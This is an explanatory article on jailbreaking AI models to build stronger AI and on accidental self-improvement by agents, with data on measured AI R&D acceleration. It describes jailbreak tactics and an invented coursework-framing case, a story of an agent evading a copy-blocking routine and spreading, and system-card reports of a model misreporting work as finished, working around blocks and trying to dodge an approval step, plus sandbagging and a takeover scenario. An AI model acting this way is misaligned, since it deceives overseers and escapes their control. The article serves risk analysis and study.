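# Jailbreaking an AI Model into Building More Capable AI, and Self-Improvement by Accident

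## What the two failures are

AI companies now use their own AI systems to build the next ones. The systems write code, run experiments and correct much of the work, while people set the direction. *What "RSI" means and why some fear it* (Scribner, 2026) reported in September that, by Anthropic's own count, AI leads about 26% of the company's research and development work and has some part in 90% of it. A system this useful to its developer could also be useful to anyone else who gets access to it, and it could produce improvements that nobody asked for.

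This creates two possible failures. In the *deliberate pathway*, a person bypasses a model's safeguards and uses the model to build more capable AI. In the *accidental pathway*, AI systems contribute to a more capable AI system without anyone intending them to. Either way, a model helps build a stronger system without the consent, and perhaps without the knowledge, of the people responsible for that model.

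### Models, agents and safeguards

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, many billions of numbers that are set by training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. Later stages reward particular kinds of answer. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the method behind much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. The model attempts a problem with a checkable answer, a program marks the attempt right or wrong, and training makes text like the successful attempts more likely.

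All of this takes compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models and to test research ideas. The largest models need data centres full of specialised chips. The finished weights are just a file, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model or train it further. If the developer publishes the file, the model is called *open-weight*. The developers of the strongest models mostly keep the file private and let users send requests to their servers.

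A model on its own only produces text. To make an *agent*, a programmer wraps the model in a *scaffold* of code, prompts, tools and memory. The scaffold sends the model a task, a record of what has happened so far and a list of tools, such as a code editor or a browser. The model replies with a choice of tool and instructions for using it. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model, repeating until the task is finished. A programmer can therefore improve an agent without changing the model's weights, by rewriting the prompts or adding a tool. Because a scaffold is mostly code and agents can write code, an agent can make these changes too.

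*Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (Herd, 2025) says that developers train current models towards roughly four objectives: predicting text, following instructions, refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems. *Refusal training* serves the third objective by changing the weights so that the model itself declines certain requests. A *safety classifier* is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful.

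A *jailbreak* is one or more inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. The user might present the request as fiction, translate it into a rare language or split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts. Many jailbreaks produce one answer and then stop working. A *universal jailbreak* gets past the safeguards for a whole class of forbidden behaviour. Universal jailbreaks matter more here because building an AI system takes thousands of requests over weeks or months.

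Herd judged in May 2025 that every language model could be jailbroken and that models were not becoming noticeably more resistant, based on informal reports that skilled hobbyists broke each new model within an hour or so. Developers have had a year and a half since then to work on the problem, so that judgment may be out of date. Herd's underlying worry was that training a model to be more inclined to follow instructions also makes it more inclined to follow them when they come from the wrong person, and this is less likely to have changed.

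### AI-assisted development and recursive self-improvement

The idea that machines might build better machines predates current AI. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, found an early form of the idea in a 1949 lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann, who described automata that each produce a more complex automaton. He found a fuller version in a 1959 paper by Good. Good was in favour of building the ultraintelligent machine, and the abstract of his 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early.

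Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later popularised the term *recursive self-improvement*. It means that AI systems improve the process that makes AI systems, so that each generation is better at producing the next. Plenty of software improves itself without doing this, such as the program Yampolskiy (2015) describes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, which speeds up other programs. If a programmer runs it on its own source code, it might gain 20% in speed the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. Recursive improvement requires that the system also get better at improving itself. A system that engineered a faster kind of memory would qualify, but buying more memory for a system would not count.

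Yampolskiy also uses the term *indirect* recursive improvement, for when human scientists build AI with software tools that improve from one generation to the next while the scientists themselves do not. AI-assisted development, as companies practise it in 2026, began as indirect improvement but has been moving away from it as the tools take over more of the scientists' work.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes how much such a loop might yield using a number from nuclear engineering, *k*, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, ran at a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. For AI, *k* is the average number of further improvements of the same size that one improvement leads to. Broadly, the gains die out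 if *k* is below 1, compound slowly if it is just above 1, and run away if it is much higher. Yudkowsky expects fast, abrupt gains. The economist Robin Hanson expects a mostly slow accumulation of improvements with no sharp change, according to the summary of their dispute in LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement*.

Scribner wrote in September 2026 that AI had not yet reached recursive self-improvement, and Der Spiegel (2026) quoted Anthropic's view that recursively self-improving systems "could arrive before most institutions are prepared." Salvaggio is more doubtful, because models have improved fastest at tasks that a program can grade, and a program can't grade the choice of a research direction. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which researchers gave agents the questions from unpublished papers. The agents managed the engineering but did not change course when an approach had plainly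 failed.

Neither of the two failures requires recursion. A single unauthorised model that is stronger than anything before it is already a failure, even if it never helps to build a successor. This dispute therefore matters less for whether a failure has occurred than for how far the damage could go afterwards.

### The deliberate pathway

Five conditions have to hold together.

1. *A capable model.* Its help has to make a real difference to someone who is building AI. A model that only explains textbook methods adds little.
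2. *A person with a motive.* This could be a rival company that wants to save research time, a criminal group that wants a model without refusals, or an enthusiast who thinks the restrictions are silly. The person need not intend any harm.
3. *A way past the safeguards.* A jailbreak is one. Others avoid the safeguards altogether, for instance by stealing the weights or misusing a *helpful-only* model, a version without refusals that a company keeps for testing or research.
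4. *Enough compute.* A jailbreak supplies advice and code but no chips.
5. *A result stronger than what existed.* Otherwise the person has made a copy, or a poor imitation.

The developer of the helping model has the most control over the third condition, which is the one Anthropic's June 2026 limits on AI-development help address. The fourth may be the hardest for most people to meet. Someone with a handful of rented chips cannot pretrain a frontier model, however good the advice, but could retrain an open-weight model or write a better scaffold, since both cost far less. The fifth condition is ambiguous because "stronger" needs a baseline. The problem is more local if the new model beats only those its builder could already get than if it beats every model in the world.

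In an invented case, an engineer at a small firm has a large cluster of chips on a three-month lease and an open-weight model that is a year behind the best. The leading hosted model refuses to help plan a big training run. On a forum, the engineer finds a prompt that presents every request as university coursework, and the refusals stop. Over the next eleven weeks, the hosted model debugs the training code, writes thousands of practice problems and chooses which experiments are worth running. The new model is better at AI research than the hosted model, and it has no refusals because the engineer never added any. The hosted model's developer finds out when the engineer posts the new model's weights online.

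*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, 2024) makes a more extreme version of this argument. Suppose developers build very capable AI that obeys its owner. As more people own such systems, someone will eventually order theirs to hide, improve itself and take over, and Herd thinks the first to attack probably wins. This scenario doesn't require a jailbreak, since the owner gives the order, but Herd added the following year that any user could give it if advanced systems are as easy to jailbreak as the models of 2025.

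Herd also gave reasons why it might not happen. A few owners with similar values could act together to stop further spread, and the nuclear powers have survived a comparable standoff, though there are only nine of them. A commenter's stronger objection was that if striking first really wins, the first owner of such a system could use that advantage to stop anyone else from building one, so there would never be many owners. Herd replied that such a move could work and still be bloody, so decent people would put it off and the worst actor might go first. In later edits, however, Herd leaned toward the commenter's view and predicted that the first groups will probably try it before the technology spreads. The argument therefore depends on how many people ever hold such systems. The deliberate pathway requires much less than Herd's scenario, because it needs only one person who wants a better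 model, even if that person has no plan to take over anything.

### The accidental pathway

The accidental chain involves no bad actor. It starts with a capable agent, one whose changes to code, tools or training data make things better. It also requires a task or training process that rewards gains in ability. The instructions don't have to say "become more capable", because a target such as "fix more bugs per hour" rewards it indirectly. The gains must also persist. An agent's working record normally disappears when the task ends, and any trick it found disappears too, unless the trick ends up in a memory file, a shared library of tools, a message board that other agents read, or the data for the next round of training. Finally, nobody must notice in time, because early on a person who saw what was happening could delete the file or cancel the training run.

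In another invented case, a software company sets several hundred agents to work on bug reports and scores them by fixes per hour. The agents share a folder for notes. One of them writes a script that splits a hard bug into parts and hands the parts to copies of itself, then saves it to the folder, where other agents find and improve it. The fix rate climbs, which managers attribute to better bug reports. Each month an automated job trains the next version of the model on the most successful transcripts, so the new version splits up problems and directs copies without the script. By the fourth month, the model can run machine-learning experiments that the original could not. The company has never tested it for this ability because everyone there thinks of it as a bug-fixing model.

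The bug-fixing agents have no plan to improve themselves, so an investigator who searched their records for plotting would find none and could wrongly conclude that all was well. In the more familiar story, the AI means to improve itself. Muehlhauser traces that story back to Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*, in which a computer worm works out how to raise its own intelligence, fakes its death and grows in secret. There are also serious arguments for worrying about such an AI. According to LessWrong's summary, Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro each argued that a self-improving intelligence would probably acquire certain instrumental values, which are useful for almost any goal.

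Accidental self-improvement also differs from a company automating its research on purpose. Scribner cites an OpenAI employee who described AI systems that largely train new experimental models by themselves, running experiments as people direct. Somebody chose to do that and presumably checks the results. The distinction depends on what people intended, so such a company can still have an accident if some of the gain comes through a loop it never planned.

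A cautionary story written in 2023 by participants in the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, has elements of both failures. Its programmers build an agent that rewrites its own scaffold to raise its average score on a set of tests, and they add a routine to stop it from running copies of itself. The agent treats the resulting error as a bug, works around it with an outside model's help, and spreads to other servers. A developer finds out only because far too many test results come in. The programmers intended the self-improvement but not the copying. Later in the story, the operators of large models block requests to help agents improve themselves, and some agents get past the block by translating or compressing their prompts. These agents jailbreak the models without a person directing them, so a defence against one failure may also have to work against the other. The writers said that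 the story was not a prediction and that they were speculating about how far such self-improvement could go.

Older classifications do not quite fit these two failures. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorted dangerous systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment, and by cause: on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or "independently", through changes the system makes to itself. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, used this scheme as the starting point for its own classification of causes. The deliberate pathway fits fairly well under "on purpose, after deployment", which covers people who hack an AI, lie to it or order it to do harm. The accidental one falls between "by mistake" and "independently", because people made the error in the set-up but the system made the improvements. Yampolskiy's scheme also covers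 how a given AI became dangerous, whereas in both failures the original model may stay as safe as it was while the danger lies in a new one.

### Why the result could be dangerous

A new model does not automatically inherit the old one's safeguards. Refusal training is in one model's weights, and the classifiers run on one company's servers, so someone who trains a separate model has to add both again. On the deliberate pathway, that person may have built the new model specifically to avoid them. On the accidental pathway, the refusals may carry over from one version to the next, but the developer designed and tested them for a weaker system.

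The builders may also not know what their model can do. A developer who sets out to build a frontier model can plan tests for dangerous abilities before release. The engineer with the leased chips has no testing programme, and the bug-fixing company has no reason to think it needs one. Scribner reports research in which some unwanted traits passed from one model to another through training data, so a flaw in the helping model could also appear in the new system without its builders knowing.

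Not every unauthorised gain would be a catastrophe. Yudkowsky expects very fast progress once a self-improvement loop starts, but says the outcome depends on the AI's goals. Many accidental gains would only make a system slightly better at fixing bugs. The worrying cases are those where the new system can do something the people around it have not prepared for, and nobody checks for weeks or months.

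## Measuring whether a model can speed up AI development

Both pathways need a model that is good at AI research. Evaluators can test for this by giving a model research tasks and comparing its results with those of human experts. These tasks are quick to run, but most are now too easy for recent models. A company that already uses the model can also check whether its own progress has sped up. This is closer to what people worry about, but most of the evidence is available only inside the company.

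### Thresholds

The leading developers have each defined how much research ability they would treat as dangerous. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches *High* if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches *Critical* if it can fully automate AI research. As evidence of this, OpenAI would accept either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

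The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. One covers models that have made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The other covers models that could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost.

Anthropic's threshold is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the safety document released with them in June, describes two ways to cross the threshold. Either the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration" for reasons probably related to automated research. For the second, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

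Version 2.2 of the policy had a much lower first threshold, called AI R&D-4, which a model would reach if it could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. An evaluator could test for that by giving the model a junior researcher's tasks. Only someone with the company's data can detect a doubling of the whole company's pace, and only after it has begun.

The wording changed again in July. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic must now observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must be "plausibly" due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs, so Anthropic does not have to prove the cause.

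These levels all describe how much a model helps a company that already has top researchers and a lot of compute. They are a poor guide to how much it could help an outsider, since a model that barely speeds up Anthropic might still let a small firm attempt work it could never have staffed. Anthropic judged the new model to be below the threshold, but still launched Fable 5 with classifiers that intervene when a user asks for help with frontier AI development, because it worried about speeding up other developers.

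### From faster coding to faster progress

Companies often describe AI's contribution by its share of the work, as Anthropic does when it counts AI as leading about 26% of its research and development. A share of the work, or of the code, doesn't measure how much faster the project goes. Suppose coding takes 40 hours of a 100-hour research project, and AI makes coding ten times faster. Coding then takes 4 hours and everything else still takes 60, so the project takes 64 hours and goes about 1.56 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 60 hours, a speed-up of only about 1.67 times.

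The gain in overall AI progress is smaller still than the gain in a researcher's output, as *My picture of the present in AI* explains. Engineering is only part of the labour, and better algorithms depend on compute for experiments as well as labour. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data. The estimated speed-up in overall progress is therefore only about 1.2 times.

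This reasoning can also give too low an estimate, because it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. When coding takes less time, researchers can do more of the work that needs a lot of code. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes an Anthropic researcher who said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas.

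Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, tried to estimate how much coding agents increase researchers' output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025, and found that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output under every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The result depends heavily on the assumption about quality and concision, since an agent can easily write 300 lines where a person would have written 100.

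Asking people how much faster they work is not enough to establish how much a model speeds up AI development. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but the median estimates of how much more valuable the work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR suspects this is because they had in mind its earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

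Controlled trials avoid the problem of self-report, but they can be biased by which tasks and developers they include. METR (2026) found in February that its study of software developers was systematically missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably many of the heaviest AI users. The result is therefore likely to be a lower bound on the speedup from AI, and METR expects this bias to grow as developers expect more from AI.

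### What Anthropic's tests found

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic used Mythos 5 to measure what the model could do. To judge whether it could replace researchers, the company relied mostly on the experience of its staff, who had used the model heavily before release. They did not think it came close to replacing them, especially the senior ones.

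Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the model. In 41 of them, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it was not, and in 9 it worked around a block instead of stopping. In one case, the model was monitoring a software release and reported no errors. It had searched for only one type of error, while about 77,000 of another type accumulated. In another case, it tried to put a person's name on its own code so that the change would need one approval instead of two, but a permission check stopped it.

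These serious lapses are good evidence that the model could not run a research group alone. They are much weaker evidence about whether it could speed up AI development, because a model that makes a bad mistake in one session out of twenty could still save its users a great deal of time in the other nineteen.

To measure acceleration, Anthropic relied partly on the Anthropic ECI (AECI), its version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, which Anthropic plots over time for successive models to see whether the rate of progress changes. Mythos 5 scored 161.29, while the previous best model, Mythos Preview, released in April, scored 158.91. Both were above the old trend line by about the same amount. Anthropic took this as a sign that progress had jumped once and then continued at the old rate, because compounding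 acceleration should have put Mythos 5 further above the line than Mythos Preview.

Two models released about two months apart are weak evidence for that. Their scores differed by 2.4 points, and the 95% interval around the Mythos 5 score was about eight points wide, so a steeper slope would have looked much like a one-time jump. Anthropic also cited internal measures of its research speed, most of which it did not publish. It said they showed a real acceleration, mainly in engineering and less in research judgment, but well short of a sustained doubling.

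Anthropic had designed its older research tasks as rule-out tests. A model that failed them almost certainly lacked the skills to speed up research. The tasks were no longer much use because Mythos 5 passed the human threshold on all but one. In one task, it made the training of a small language model 69.6 times faster on average, while a person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The exception was building a compiler, where it passed 85.3% of the complex tests, below the threshold of 90%.

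METR separately tested an early version of Mythos 5, using 38 of its own hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not find an upper limit to its abilities. However, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in a more open-ended research task. METR thought the model probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would need more time and information.

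Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, reached much the same conclusion. Anthropic judged that the new model was well below its human researchers and that the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with existing trends. METR again agreed, based on its own testing.

The poor choices METR saw on its open-ended task fit Salvaggio's example of agents that stuck with failed approaches. Those agents had to notice for themselves that an idea wasn't working. Someone who wants a better training method can usually measure whether a new one works, so weak judgment may be less of an obstacle on either pathway than in open-ended research.

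### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

The most thorough outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, from mid-August to late October. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they reviewed benchmark results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They did not test the unreleased models themselves. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but accepts free use of their models.

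Brinsa reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers "well-specified tasks", those with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The public part of the case relies mostly on the AECI. In METR's main analysis, scores after October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which may make the later rise look steeper than it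 was.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The choice of benchmarks also matters. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guessed that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, and that Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end. Todd would watch Anthropic's index more closely because coding agents are more likely to start a feedback loop.

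Faster progress does not by itself show that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures, and the best explanation seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores jumped once and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. A new training method could produce that pattern even if people did all the research.

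METR also considered other causes and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. This figure is a subjective judgment, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

In informal Slack polls, the same staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argued that a twelvefold speedup fits surprisingly well with a doubling of progress.

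This argument is the coding example in reverse. AI capabilities improve through more training compute and better algorithms. For the overall rate of progress to double while compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply the whole increase. If they used to contribute half of all progress, they would have to improve three times as fast. If they used to contribute two-thirds, the figure would be two and a half. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

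Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally, so if only labour increases, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour. To find improvements two to three times as fast, a company needs four to nine times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra roughly estimates that the company needs ten times as much. A twelvefold personal speed-up and a twofold company speed-up can therefore both be true, although this doesn't make the Slack poll more reliable.

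### Why the system cards and METR's estimate differ

Anthropic's June and September system cards estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR's November estimate was about two. Some of the difference is due to timing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed out that the estimate had been rising from one document to the next. It was 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, and about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model.

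METR also had data on newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz argued that the released models alone can still be read as showing a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, which is how Anthropic read the figures in June. Adding the unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend and moves the estimate to about 1.9. A company's strongest model may already be helping its researchers months before outsiders can test it, if they ever can, so anyone who judges the danger from public releases is relying on outdated information.

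Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold also depends on how the threshold is defined. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times what it was and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to only about 1.7 times. That falls slightly short of the standard in the June card, a sustained doubling attributable to AI. The July wording requires a doubling that is plausibly due to AI, which Anthropic would meet if 1.9 were rounded up to 2. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In the filing for its stock market listing, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

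Anthropic described the speedup differently in the public and private versions of its August risk report. In the public version, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

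All of this is consistent with Anthropic's finding that its models cannot replace its researchers, because a tool can double a team's output without being able to do any member's job. METR (2026) had already objected in May, in its review of an earlier risk report, that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. On the question of pace, METR's estimate deserves more weight than the cards because it is more recent and includes the unreleased models, but its range is wide enough to include a fairly modest speed-up.

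### What the methods can miss

A test measures what a model does with a particular prompt, scaffold and time limit, which may be well short of what it can do. Getting the most out of a model is called *elicitation*, and Anthropic's results show how easily it can fail. When asked to speed up the training of a small model, Claude Opus 4.8 achieved an average speedup of 32.6 times, compared with 50.7 times for the older Opus 4.7. The transcripts showed that Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of improvements and judged the result good enough, though its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7. A determined user could tell the model to keep going, so the average understates the speedup that user could get.

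Differences in hardware can also distort the results. While preparing the June card, Anthropic discovered that earlier runs of this task had used whichever type of processor was available. When it repeated them on a fixed type, Mythos Preview's score rose by 43%.

A model might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5 found no sign of this. The company also found that the model often recognised that it was being tested, sometimes without mentioning this in its written reasoning, which makes it harder to rule out that a model behaves differently outside tests. Everyday use offers some protection, because staff could notice if a model worked better for them than it did on tests.

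Evaluators are also running out of good tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. Once a model passes every task in a set, a high score no longer distinguishes a useful assistant from one that could transform the field.

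Developers then have to rely on their own experience, and they are judging their own products. In its May review, METR considered the staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research. The sample was too small and the answer options too coarse to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. The examples of mistakes in the June card have a similar weakness, because Anthropic chose them and used Claude to find them.

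Outside reviewers can correct for some of this, but their readers still depend on what the company lets them publish. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential details from helping other developers go faster. Even people who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The worry about helping competitors is reasonable, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would also be useful to someone on the deliberate pathway. But the redactions leave readers with only a benchmark trend that could mean anything from 1.1 to 2.9 and METR's statement that the hidden evidence supports a figure near two.

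## Estimating how far a loop of improvement would run

Two opposing effects determine whether a model that speeds up AI research sets off a runaway process. Better AI makes research faster, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Progress accelerates if the first effect is stronger and slows if the second is. Economists have a standard equation for weighing the two. It also helps estimate how far someone with a jailbroken model and modest compute could get, which cannot be determined from measurements inside Anthropic.

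### The feedback equation

Call the quality of AI software *A*, measured by how much work the software gets out of a given amount of compute. Call research effort *R*, which could be the number of researchers, human or AI. The equation is:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The constant *c* sets the pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same team grows the software half as fast each time *A* doubles. The economist Charles Jones introduced this kind of equation in 1995 to describe technology in general, and researchers have since adapted it to AI, as Ord (2026) explains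 in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

With a fixed team, progress always slows. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months, the second takes twelve and the third takes twenty-four. The first five doublings together take more than fifteen years.

The picture changes once AI does the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in step with *A* even though nobody buys more compute. Each doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The doublings get shorter if λ is larger than β and longer if it is smaller. Here are three cases with λ = 1 and a first doubling of six months:

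| β | First five doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0, 3.4 | about 23 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 1.25 | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1, 12 | about 44 months |

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. In all three cases the software ends up 32 times as good, but a fairly small change in β nearly doubles the time this takes, and the difference in time grows with each further doubling of software quality.

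In the fastest case, the equation fits infinitely many doublings into about 46 months, which nobody expects to happen. Ord shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time for one trip around the loop also shrinks towards zero. The sixth doubling would take three months, and a single large training run can already take that long, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Developers can shorten the trip by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but it is unclear how much progress they could make this way.

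### What the published estimates say

Researchers usually report the ratio of λ to β, which they call *r*. As with Yudkowsky's *k*, the loop accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated *r* for three areas of AI by comparing growth in published papers with improvement in software. Its central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The uncertainty was large, and only the 90% interval for language models, about 1.1 to 3.2, was entirely above 1.

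Chan and colleagues calculated what these estimates would imply if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which most versions of the model rule out. Capping λ at 1 while keeping the ratio of λ to β the same would lengthen the 17 months to about 23. The result therefore depends much more on the assumption that nothing else holds research back than on whether λ is capped.

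The estimates of *r* could also be too high or too low. They come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from bigger computers. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better scaffolds.

A deeper problem is that the equation treats many weak researchers as a substitute for one strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research it does per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute is spread over more and more tasks. A self-sustaining loop needs both to improve fast enough.

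Tadepalli estimated a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, where a return above 1 is enough for the loop to take off. Efficiency is therefore the tighter limit, and its 95% interval ran from 0.45 to 2.52. The loop took off in 49% of the simulations, a figure that mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving. It took off in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments and training.

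*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. It uses Epoch AI's capability index, which Anthropic adapted for its own measurements. By the paper's calculation, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for that to happen. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise a lab's research output by at least 15%.

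They roughly estimated the actual figure at 9% per point by spreading a fourfold productivity gain, which Anthropic's staff had reported in April, over the 16 points between Opus 4.8 and a model released in February 2025. The staff probably overestimated the gain, which would make 9% too high. But the effect of each point seems to be growing, so an average since early 2025 may be too low for the newest models. METR later found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but that doesn't establish whether the loop is self-sustaining, because the company kept adding compute and a self-sustaining loop has to accelerate without added compute.

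In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) also estimated what would happen after full automation. They gave about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These are judgments based on the same uncertain numbers. The evidence makes a self-sustaining loop at a leading lab plausible, but it is too weak to support a much stronger conclusion.

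### How much a shortage of compute matters

All of these estimates are about a company with an enormous amount of compute. The equation can also be applied to a small operator by setting the number of AI researchers equal to compute times software efficiency. Compute then enters the equation raised to the power λ, as in Ord's version. With a thousandth of a leading lab's compute and the same software, the operator's progress would be 1,000 times slower if λ is 1 and about 32 times slower if λ is 0.5. If the lab's first doubling took six months, the operator's would take 500 years in the first case and about 16 years in the second.

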